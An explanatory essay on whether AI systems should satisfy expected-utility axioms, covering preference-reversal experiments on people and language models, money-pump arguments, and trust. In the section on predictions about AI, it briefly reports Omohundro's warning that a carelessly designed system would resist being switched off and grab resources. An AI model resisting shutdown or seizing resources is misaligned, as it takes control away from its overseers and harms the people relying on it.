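# Should AI systems be rational in the expected-value sense, and does reducing preference reversals make them safer?

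## Expected value, consistent preferences and preference reversals

A preference reversal occurs when someone ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when putting a price on each. Suppose a small business uses a language model to sort its sales leads. One lead has an 80% chance of bringing in a $350 job, and the other has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. Both are worth $280 on average (0.8 × $350 = 0.2 × $1,400). When the owner asks which lead to call first, the model recommends the one with the 80% chance. When the owner asks in a separate session what price to accept for each lead, the model puts the higher price on the one with the 20% chance, reversing its ranking.

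The example adapts one in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that reports this pattern in four models. (The post's author gives the first job as $300 and treats the leads as equal, but an 80% chance of $300 is worth only $240.)

In classical decision theory, an agent is rational if its choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should meet that standard and whether training them to avoid preference reversals would make them safer. Both debates draw on a theory and experiments that predate language models.

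### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. An agent that maximized expected value in dollars would be indifferent between the two leads and would choose either one over a guaranteed $279, but most people are more cautious.

Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over how much the agent values each outcome. An agent might value money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to it. The second lead then has an expected utility of 0.2 × √1,400, or about 7.5. A sure $56 has the same utility, so the agent would sell the lead for anything above $56, although it is worth $280 on average. This is strong risk aversion, but it is consistent. The first lead has an expected utility of 0.8 × √350, or about 15, which equals the utility of a sure $224. The agent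 therefore chooses the first lead and also puts the higher price on it.

Risk aversion alone therefore cannot produce the reversal in the opening example. A utility function risk-averse enough to rank the first lead higher in a choice also gives that lead the higher selling price. A less risk-averse function ranks the second lead higher in both tasks.

### The four axioms and what the theorem proves

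The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to examine whether reward maximization can express every goal. Below, A, B and C are options, which may be gambles. A ≽ B means the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and A ~ B means it is indifferent. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

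- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The agent may rank two options as exactly equal, but it may not lack a ranking.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same coin flip for a banana or chocolate.
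- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. First, A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

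The sales leads show how utilities can be derived from an agent's rankings alone, without inspecting how it reaches them. We can set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $1,400 at 1. By continuity, some chance of $1,400 is exactly as good to the agent as $350 for sure. For the square-root agent that chance is 50%, so the utility of $350 is 0.5. By independence, replacing the $350 in the first lead with a 50% chance of $1,400 leaves the lead exactly as good as before. The first lead is then equivalent to a 40% chance of $1,400, so its utility is 0.4. The second lead is a 20% chance of the same prize, so its utility is 0.2 and the agent prefers the first.

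The theorem therefore represents an agent's preferences, not its motives. If an agent satisfies the axioms, an observer can describe it as maximizing the expectation of some function, but the agent may not compute that function or want anything at all. Other theorems in decision theory have the same "if and only if" form. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses three of them, covering probabilities, preferences, and expected utility with subjective probabilities, to check a language model's answers to synthetic problems without human labels. An important limit, stated in the August version, is that coherence (Andrews's term for consistency) does not restrict which objective would rationalize the behavior, so a model with a harmful objective could pass as easily as one with a good objective.

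A preference reversal conflicts with the axioms because a selling price should be the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lead. Suppose an agent chooses the first lead but sets a higher price on the second. The second lead is then as good as some amount x, and the first is as good as a smaller amount y. The agent prefers x to y, so by transitivity it should have chosen the second lead. Either its preferences are not transitive, or the choice and pricing questions do not measure the same preferences. Psychologists had to decide between these explanations for people's reversals long before anyone tested a language model.

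### The experiments on people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected value. One bet, the P-bet, had a high chance of a small prize. The other, the D-bet (originally called the "$ bet"), had a lower chance of a large prize. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the D-bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

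In the first experiment 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets singly and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The students chose the P-bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) always reversed, putting a higher price on the D-bet whenever they had chosen the P-bet. Most students (144) never made the opposite reversal, which was to choose the D-bet and then put a higher price on the P-bet. Students who reversed rated the strength of their choices just as high as students who did not, so indifference does not explain the result.

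In the second experiment, subjects gave buying prices instead of selling prices, and reversals were less frequent. Sellers in the first experiment asked an average of $3.56 more than expected value for the D-bets, but buyers did not overbid in this way. Buying prices are also a weaker test. A buyer receives any winnings minus the price paid, so some utility functions permit a reversal.

The third experiment used real play and gave 14 students careful instructions. The experimenter asked for every choice and price three times, reminding the students of their earlier answers before the last round. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer after each student named a price. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet and received the counteroffer. Otherwise the student played the bet. The stated price determines only whether a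 sale takes place, so a student gains nothing by exaggerating it. Six students still reversed their preferences every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more did so sometimes.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972, published in a journal in 1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic then moved the experiment to a casino in downtown Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players, several of them casino dealers themselves, staked their own money. Among bets with positive expected value, players chose the P-bet 229 times but priced the D-bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the D-bet, they priced the P-bet higher 10% of the time.

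| Experiment | People | Chose P-bet, priced D-bet higher | Chose D-bet, priced P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real play | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Las Vegas casino, favorable bets | 44 | 38.2% | 5.2% |

(Percentages are shares of all the pairs of responses that the researchers analyzed.)

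The casino game also included bets that lost money on average. Players wanted to be rid of the D-bets, which had large possible losses, and the reversal ran the other way. In 76% of the cases where they had chosen the D-bet, they put the higher value on the P-bet. Players who overpriced bets merely to keep playing would have overpriced the losing bets as well.

Economists were reluctant to accept these results. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove the effect or greatly shrink it, but it persisted. They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that no optimization principle of any kind lies behind even the simplest human choices.

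People do not always want to correct a reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students from the real-play experiment and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter described a money pump, a series of trades that would each be acceptable to them but would together leave them certain to be worse off. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

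### Why people reverse

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people process the same bet differently when pricing it than when choosing between bets. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds. The adjustment is too small, which matters most for D-bets, whose prizes are large and unlikely. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The buying-price experiment gave this account some support. The more the D-bet's prize exceeded the P-bet's, the higher people priced the D-bet relative to the P-bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

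Eye tracking supports the same conclusion. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, recorded where 24 people looked during 100 choices and 100 pricing decisions. In choices they looked more often at probabilities than at amounts (4.3 against 3.9 fixations), and in pricing they looked more often at amounts (6.7 against 6.1). The researchers also fitted the formula p × a^α, where p is the probability of winning, a is the prize and α measures the attitude to risk. An α of 1 is risk-neutral, and the square-root agent has an α of 0.5. The average α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. These two values are enough to produce the reversal in the opening example. With 0.77 the first lead scores 73 and the second 53, while with 1.03 the first scores 334 and the second 348. Looking at an amount may give it more weight or may only reflect the weight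 it already has, and the eye movements don't show which.

If intransitive preferences alone explained preference reversals, the reversals should also appear when people only make choices. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this with 184 people and two bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose repeatedly between each bet and various sure amounts, and the researchers inferred a value for each bet from these choices. Participants also stated a value for each bet and chose between the two bets eight times. Thirteen people showed reversals with the inferred values, while 118 did with the stated values, all but one of them in the classic direction. The average value of the £50 bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated. Some 85 people stated a value above £12 for that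 bet, more than the other bet could ever pay, and still chose the other bet all eight times. People's choices were mostly consistent with one another but often conflicted with the values they stated.

The remaining possible explanation is random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, with separate error rates for choices and prices. No error rates fitted their data exactly, and the closest version of the model implied that both kinds of reversal would be equally common. One kind was much more common than the other, so random error could not fully explain the reversals.

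Later work gives error a larger role in explaining preference reversals. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the safer bet and choose without mistakes, but a third of all price comparisons come out the wrong way round. People will then price the safer bet higher in only 60% of cases, although nobody's preference has changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, examined 747 experiments with this problem in mind. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing, as the older literature would predict. Yet 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences and noisy measurement. When the researchers linked the same individuals' choices and valuations and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But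 the deviations had no consistent direction, since people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the other half.

Noise does not easily explain the results of Loomes and Pogrebna, where most of those who reversed had chosen the same bet all eight times. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued bets by stating a probability instead of a sum of money. For classic pairs of a near-certain bet and a long shot, it seems likely that pricing changes how people rank the bets and that noise adds more reversals. The broader claim that people are always more cautious when choosing than when pricing now looks doubtful.

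### How researchers elicit a language model's preferences

Researchers ask language models much the same questions. The simplest format is a forced choice between two options. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes many choices between a gamble and a sure amount. When the two had equal expected value, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble in 32% of trials and GPT-5 nano in 14%. This preference for the sure amount breaks no axiom, since a risk-averse agent would show it too. GPT-4o mini's choices are harder to interpret. It took the gamble in 57% of trials when the expected values were equal and in 54% when the gamble had the lower expected value. That could reflect a taste for risk or poor attention to the numbers.

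A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preferences, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore repeat the question and measure how often the model gives each answer. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) applied choice experiments designed for people to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and used statistical models to judge whether the variation in the answers was compatible with transitive preferences. The answers were generally compatible, and the violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or instructions. Repeated choices can also be used to score each option. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* rates twelve tasks by how often two models pick them over the alternatives. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels,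 Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate a model's preferences together with its typical errors, such as a tendency to repeat its previous action or to look only one step ahead.

Researchers need both choices and prices to detect reversals. The LessWrong post describes a typical design. The author asked the model to choose between the two bets, to give a selling price for the P-bet, and to give a selling price for the D-bet. The author repeated each request ten times, always in a new session, and balanced the order in which the bets appeared. Separate sessions prevent the model from adjusting a price to match a choice it has just made. The drawback is that no single session contains both a choice and the prices, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic compared choices and prices from the same person.

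The post's rate of inconsistency is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree. Let c be the share of sessions in which the model chooses the P-bet, and v the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet exceeds one for the D-bet, with ties split evenly. The rate is then c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v. If the model chooses the P-bet in 80% of sessions and v is 0.35, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

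A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would score 0.5 on this measure without favoring either bet in either task. The author therefore also gives a lower bound, the difference between c and v, which is the least disagreement any pairing of the answers could produce. This bound is 0.45 in the example and zero for the coin-tossing model. The four models in the post had reversal rates well above zero on both measures, most of them in the classic human direction.

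### Fewer reversals without expected-value maximization

An agent that maximizes expected utility (or expected value, which is a special case) will not choose one gamble over another and then honestly set a higher selling price on the one it rejected. But an agent can avoid such preference reversals without maximizing either.

Suppose a purchasing assistant values a sure amount in full and any risky option at half its expected value. It prefers a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $150, which it values at $60. If both chances of winning are halved, it values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 and a 40% chance of $150 at $30, so it prefers the second. This pair of preferences violates independence, so the assistant can't be maximizing the expected value of any utility function. Yet its prices and choices always agree, because it derives both from the same valuation. A business could reasonably want such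 an assistant, or a risk-averse one like the square-root agent, and still object to a model that recommends one lead and puts a higher price on the other.

Requiring a model's choices and prices to agree also doesn't determine which should change. A developer could train the model to set prices that match its choices, which would make it more cautious, or to make choices that match its prices, which would make it bolder. Comparing expected values doesn't settle the question for the two sales leads, since both have an expected value of $280.

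## The case for consistency: avoiding sure losses and earning trust

The best-known argument for requiring consistency is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Another is that nobody can rely on an agent whose choices in one case don't help predict its choices in the next.

### A money pump, step by step

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the money pump with an example that dates from 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate would give up $500 of salary for one step in rank, but not $1,000 for two steps. The candidate therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean knows this and charges $20 for each exchange:

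1. The candidate pays $20 to exchange A for C, which pays $1,000 more.
2. The candidate pays $20 to exchange C for B, which has a higher rank for only $500 less.
3. The candidate pays $20 to exchange B for A, for the same reason.

The candidate holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. Each exchange looked like an improvement to the candidate, so the dean can repeat the cycle. A candidate who ranked the three contracts in any consistent order would have refused at least one exchange. The argument doesn't determine what that order should be. It assumes only that someone who really prefers one contract to another would pay at least a small amount to switch.

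An inconsistent agent can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The options include a $1 million liver transplant that would save one child and a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved more lives with less money. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, the administrator must be spending as if a life had one consistent price, even without ever having thought of one. Purchases too large for the remaining budget can cause small exceptions.

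The same reasoning applies to an agent with several goals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is worse than making no trades, whatever an orange is worth to her. For an AI system that manages a budget, this kind of waste may matter more than the dean's scheme, because it can happen without an opponent who knows the system's preferences.

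### Looking ahead

The candidate could avoid the dean's trap by thinking ahead. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple pump. He also requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational.

A candidate who knows the series of exchanges can reason backward from the end. If they held B at the third step, they would pay to exchange it for A. Exchanging C for B at the second step would therefore leave them with A, which they like less than C. So they pay $20 for C at the first step, refuse the next exchange, and have lost nothing by their own standards.

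Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a series of offers that works even against an agent that reasons in this way. Applied to the contracts, it has three steps, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. The candidate may pay $20 to keep A.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers to exchange A for C at no charge.

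At the third step the candidate would take C. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and paying $20 for A. The candidate prefers A even at that price, so they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Earlier pumps of this type were weaker because they assumed that an agent would go on trusting its own future rationality after making an irrational choice. The newer design doesn't need this assumption, because at each step the choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the series. Gustafsson describes a longer version that could extract more than $1 million, provided that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change the agent's preferences.

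Foresight therefore defeats the simple pump but does not make cyclic preferences safe.

### From cycles to the other axioms

A cycle of strict preferences is only one way to violate transitivity. Mongin (2012) pointed out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump does not cover the others.

Suppose someone cares only about the taste of their coffee. They cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but they prefer three lumps to one. This violates transitivity, which requires them to be indifferent between one lump and three if they are indifferent within each of the other pairs. But their strict preferences do not form a cycle, and they need not pay to exchange one cup for another that they like equally well.

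Gustafsson handles such cases by turning the options into gambles. Suppose a die decides how many lumps go into the cup:

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the die shows 1 or 2, and equally good otherwise. By the same comparison, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. The coffee drinker's strict preferences now form a cycle, which a trader can exploit.

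This step depends on the dominance principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that is at least as good however the die lands, and better for some rolls. The principle is plausible, but a defender of the coffee drinker can reply that each gamble gives a one-third chance of each cup, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either. The argument for full transitivity is therefore somewhat weaker than the argument against cycles.

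Yudkowsky's example for independence is a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with both chances of winning halved, so someone with both preferences violates independence.

Suppose such a person will play one of the first two gambles if a coin lands tails, and will get nothing if it lands heads. A switch determines which gamble they play, and it starts at the sure $1 million. Before the toss, the coin halves their chance of winning either gamble, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the original chances apply again, and they pay another penny to move it back. They end up one cent worse off after heads, or two cents after tails, than if they had left the switch alone.

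A person who looked ahead would not pay the first penny, knowing that they would later reverse the switch. Gustafsson describes a money pump that works even on agents that look ahead, including the purchasing assistant that values risky options at half their expected value. Suppose the assistant holds a gamble with two stages. If a coin lands heads, it gets an 80% chance of $150, and if the coin lands tails, it gets nothing. Its overall chance of getting $150 is 40%.

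Before the toss, a trader offers to go away for $1. If the assistant refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer a sure $100 in exchange for the 80% chance of $150. The assistant knows it would accept, since it values that chance at only $60. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to holding a 50% chance of $100, which it values at $25. Paying leaves it with the original gamble less $1, which it values at $29.50 (half of $59). So it pays, although it could have kept the gamble for free by refusing both offers.

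The assistant's choices always agree with its prices, so removing preference reversals would not protect an agent from this pump.

The money pump rules out preferring A to B while preferring the mixture that contains B to the one that contains A. The expected utility theorem needs a stronger form of independence, which also forbids indifference between the two mixtures. Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and a further dominance principle to defend this stronger form.

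Gustafsson's argument for continuity is weaker still. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second candy bar. Such a person would pay the same amount to remove a risk of death from an offer of two candy bars whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The payment removes a real risk, so it isn't a sure loss, though it may look foolish. Gustafsson calls his argument "almost a money-pump argument" and concedes that its main premise may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. He also notes that an agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and never suffer a sure loss. An example is an agent that minimizes the chance of the worst outcome and considers better outcomes only to break ties.

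The threat of sure losses is therefore not enough to justify expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, strong independence and continuity also depend on his argument for completeness, which works such as *There are no coherence theorems* dispute.

### A pump for preference reversals

A preference reversal seems to offer a trader an even simpler opportunity. Suppose an agent prefers the P-bet to the D-bet when choosing, but prices the P-bet at $4 and the D-bet at $5:

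1. The agent buys the D-bet for $5.
2. It swaps the D-bet for the P-bet, which it prefers.
3. It sells the P-bet for $4.

The agent has lost $1 and holds no bet. Nobody has played either bet, so luck had nothing to do with the loss.

The money pump assumes that the agent's buying and selling prices are the same. Most experiments on reversals measure selling prices, and an agent that would not sell the D-bet for less than $5 may not pay $5 to buy it. If it would pay only $3.50, the same three trades earn it 50 cents. The pump works only if the agent's buying price for the D-bet is higher than its selling price for the P-bet. People's buying and selling prices do differ. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, sellers overpriced the D-bets in a way that buyers did not.

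This premise is common in arguments about sure losses. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) states it openly, describing an agent that "will buy or sell any contract at its fair price", and uses this agent to construct a Dutch book against forecasts that shift predictably. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60%, but its own forecasts imply that this probability will average 50% after the next piece of news. A bookmaker charges the model 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bookmaker also pays the model 50 cents for a promise to pay whatever the ticket is worth after the news. Once the news arrives, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at its new price, which is what the model owes on the promise, so the model loses 10 cents whatever the news is.

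Yudkowsky concedes that offering to buy and sell at the same price is a bad idea in real life, because a better-informed trader can choose which side to take. A gap between buying and selling prices can therefore be sensible, and it protects an agent from the simplest money pump that exploits preference reversals. Yudkowsky treats single-price bets as shorthand for longer arguments that assume only that the agent prefers more of a good to less.

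It does not protect the agent from every money pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's design can exploit a reversal without selling the agent a bet. Suppose the agent already owns the D-bet and knows that a trader will make up to three offers. First, the agent can pay 25 cents to end the dealing. If it refuses, the trader will offer $4.50 for the D-bet. If it refuses again, the trader will offer to swap the D-bet for the P-bet.

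The agent would accept the swap. Its second decision is therefore between $4.50 and the P-bet, which it prices at $4, so it would take the money. Its first decision is then between selling the D-bet for $4.50 and paying 25 cents to keep it. It would not sell for less than $5, so it pays the 25 cents, although it could have kept the bet for free.

Both versions also assume that the agent will trade at the prices it states. Loomes and Pogrebna's results cast doubt on this for people, whose stated value for the long shot was far above what their choices implied. If a trader offered them that bet for just under their stated value, they might well refuse to buy it. A reversal is most dangerous when an agent's stated price is binding, as when a company lets a model submit bids or set prices.

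### Sticking to a plan

Another defense is to make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In the dean's second scheme, the candidate could resolve to refuse all three offers and would then keep contract A for free. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to the money-pump argument.

The most direct version of this defense has the agent follow the plan even when it would now prefer not to. At the last offer, the candidate can have A or C, prefers C, and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against a preference one holds at the moment of choice if that preference already accounts for everything one cares about. If the candidate instead comes to prefer A to C, anyone using this defense concedes that the original preferences were the problem.

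The candidate might also make it impossible to deviate, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original problem did not include. The dean could then make that option expensive enough that the candidate would not choose it.

A subtler defense counts the history as part of the outcome. The candidate might value keeping to a plan, or dislike having paid for something that was available for free. The outcome "A after paying needlessly" would then differ from "A", and the preferences might no longer form a cycle. Gustafsson answers that caring about a lost opportunity for its own sake is irrational, since the loss is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

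These replies rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on options that are already gone. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming an agent without a memory. That objection is slightly too strong, because the agent can remember the earlier options but must not treat them as a reason for its choice now. Gustafsson defended the principle in a later forum exchange, writing that what an agent could have chosen earlier should not concern it now.

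Gustafsson's replies are fairly convincing when applied to a person. If the candidate now prefers C and nobody will benefit from loyalty to the old plan, refusing C seems pointless. The replies are less decisive for software, because a developer could keep a record of past offers and block any trade that would return the system to an earlier position on worse terms. A system with such a rule might still count as irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but it would not keep paying the dean to cycle through the same options.

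Gustafsson's argument requires only that a money pump be possible. He says it does not aim to show that avoiding cyclic preferences is useful or that they are likely to do harm. A developer who wants a practical reason to train for consistency needs to know whether inconsistent models actually lose money.

The defenses also require abilities that a deployed model may lack. A language model that answers each request in a new session cannot stick to a plan, or notice that it is buying back something it has just sold, unless someone gives it a record of earlier sessions. It also can't look ahead to offers it doesn't know about. Such a model is in much the same position as the candidate in the dean's first scheme, who falls for even the simplest pump.

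### From a standard of rationality to a prediction about AI

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the money-pump argument to predict that self-improving systems would represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behavior. He explained the reasoning in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Omohundro argues that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or be vulnerable to exploitation, meaning it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Competitors have an incentive to exploit such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. But these pressures affect only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit. A system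 that could inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible weakness and have a reason to remove each one, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

Yudkowsky's version is more cautious. He grants that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute. He predicts that if people cannot catch a very capable system wasting resources by its own standards, they can describe it, at least approximately, as maximizing expected utility. The system might still make circular choices too subtle for them to notice. He also says that his examples are informal arguments, not proofs.

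The prediction is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites competition and theorems about consistent preferences as reasons to model agents as maximizers. It adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. It calls the model's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

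It is less clear how much this prediction tells us about behavior. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that pressure toward consistency is also pressure toward pursuing goals. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices could frustrate, and that any sequence of actions is consistent with a utility function that ranks that sequence highest. For example, the candidate who paid the dean $60 could have wanted to do exactly that. Predicting that a system will be consistent therefore tells us something about its behavior only if we also make assumptions about what it cares about, such as money or the survival of patients.

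Predicting that advanced AI will become consistent is also different from claiming that it should. Omohundro offered his prediction largely as a warning. He argued in his talk that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to steal resources if it were carelessly designed. Someone who agrees with him might want to delay or prevent the change he predicts.

Conversely, a business could doubt that AI systems will become consistent without help and still want consistency from a model that spends its money, because the business, as the principal, pays for the model's mistakes. That reason applies to today's systems, whatever happens to systems that rewrite themselves. Whether systems will become consistent without help depends on how strong the pressures toward consistency are and how hard each inconsistency is to remove. A proof that a money pump is possible doesn't show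 that systems will become consistent or that a business should want them to be.

### The argument from trust

Inconsistency might matter even if nobody ever lost money through it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that trusting an autonomous agent, human or artificial, requires confidence that its values are reasonable, meaning within the range a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent, so that its choices in different situations fit together. Even if an agent has chosen acceptably in every case anyone has checked, nobody has grounds to rely on it if those choices are no evidence of how it will choose in the next one.

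The small business with two sales leads shows what is at stake. Suppose the model recommends calling the lead with an 80% chance of a job before the riskier one. If the chance then rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the owner will expect the same recommendation. If the model now recommends the riskier lead, the owner can no longer infer anything from its past advice and has to check every decision. Delegating the work would then save little effort. (Ajayi and colleagues test models with changes of this general kind, strengthening the feature that makes one option attractive.)

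Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. They can test a model in only a limited number of situations and must judge from the results how it will act in others. Ajayi and colleagues therefore consider coherent values "probably a necessary precondition" for agents that people can trust to act safely outside their training conditions. They extend the argument to cooperation, since people and other AI systems can plan around an agent only if its commitments are stable.

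Unlike the money pump, this argument does not assume an opponent, a series of trades or anything about buying and selling prices. It also gives people a reason to care about consistency in choices that do not involve money. But it supports a different requirement, because an overseer needs a pattern that carries over to new cases. The axioms of expected utility theory neither guarantee such a pattern nor are necessary for one.

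The purchasing assistant violates independence, but anyone who knows that it halves the value of risky options can predict all its choices. An agent could also satisfy every axiom and still surprise its overseers, because its utility function depended on a feature they had never thought to vary. Ajayi and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that philosophers consider it easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and they propose judging coherence by whether the preferences extend to new cases.

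Preference reversals undermine trust by making a model harder to predict. An owner who has often seen a model choose the safer of two leads will expect it to put a higher price on that lead, but a model with reversals puts the higher price on the riskier one. The harm depends on how regular the reversals are. If the model always overprices long shots, the owner can learn to correct for this, but past answers are a much less useful guide if the direction changes with the wording of the question.

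## The case against the classical axioms as a requirement

Critics of the requirement argue that an AI system can be capable, hard to exploit and good at its job without satisfying every axiom of expected utility theory. Some deny that violating the axioms must lead to losses. Others accept that it can, but think the drawbacks of preventing every such loss would outweigh the benefits.

### What the theorems establish

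Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found none that supports the claim.

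| Theorem | What it establishes | What the claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | A link between violating an axiom and losing something |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms (Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences) | The same link |
| Dutch book theorems | Bets exist that guarantee a loss to any agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability, or that updates them in a nonstandard way | Any restriction on preferences |
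| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any restriction on preferences, and a link to losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies, but it does not apply to an agent that cannot rank some of its options. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they are not theorems and rest on substantive assumptions, such as Gustafsson's principle that options no longer available should not affect a choice.

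Several readers objected to the title of Thornley's post because they use "coherence theorem" for any result that derives a property of an agent from plausible principles, which includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Thornley accepted that usage but replied that it does not make the claim about dominated strategies true.

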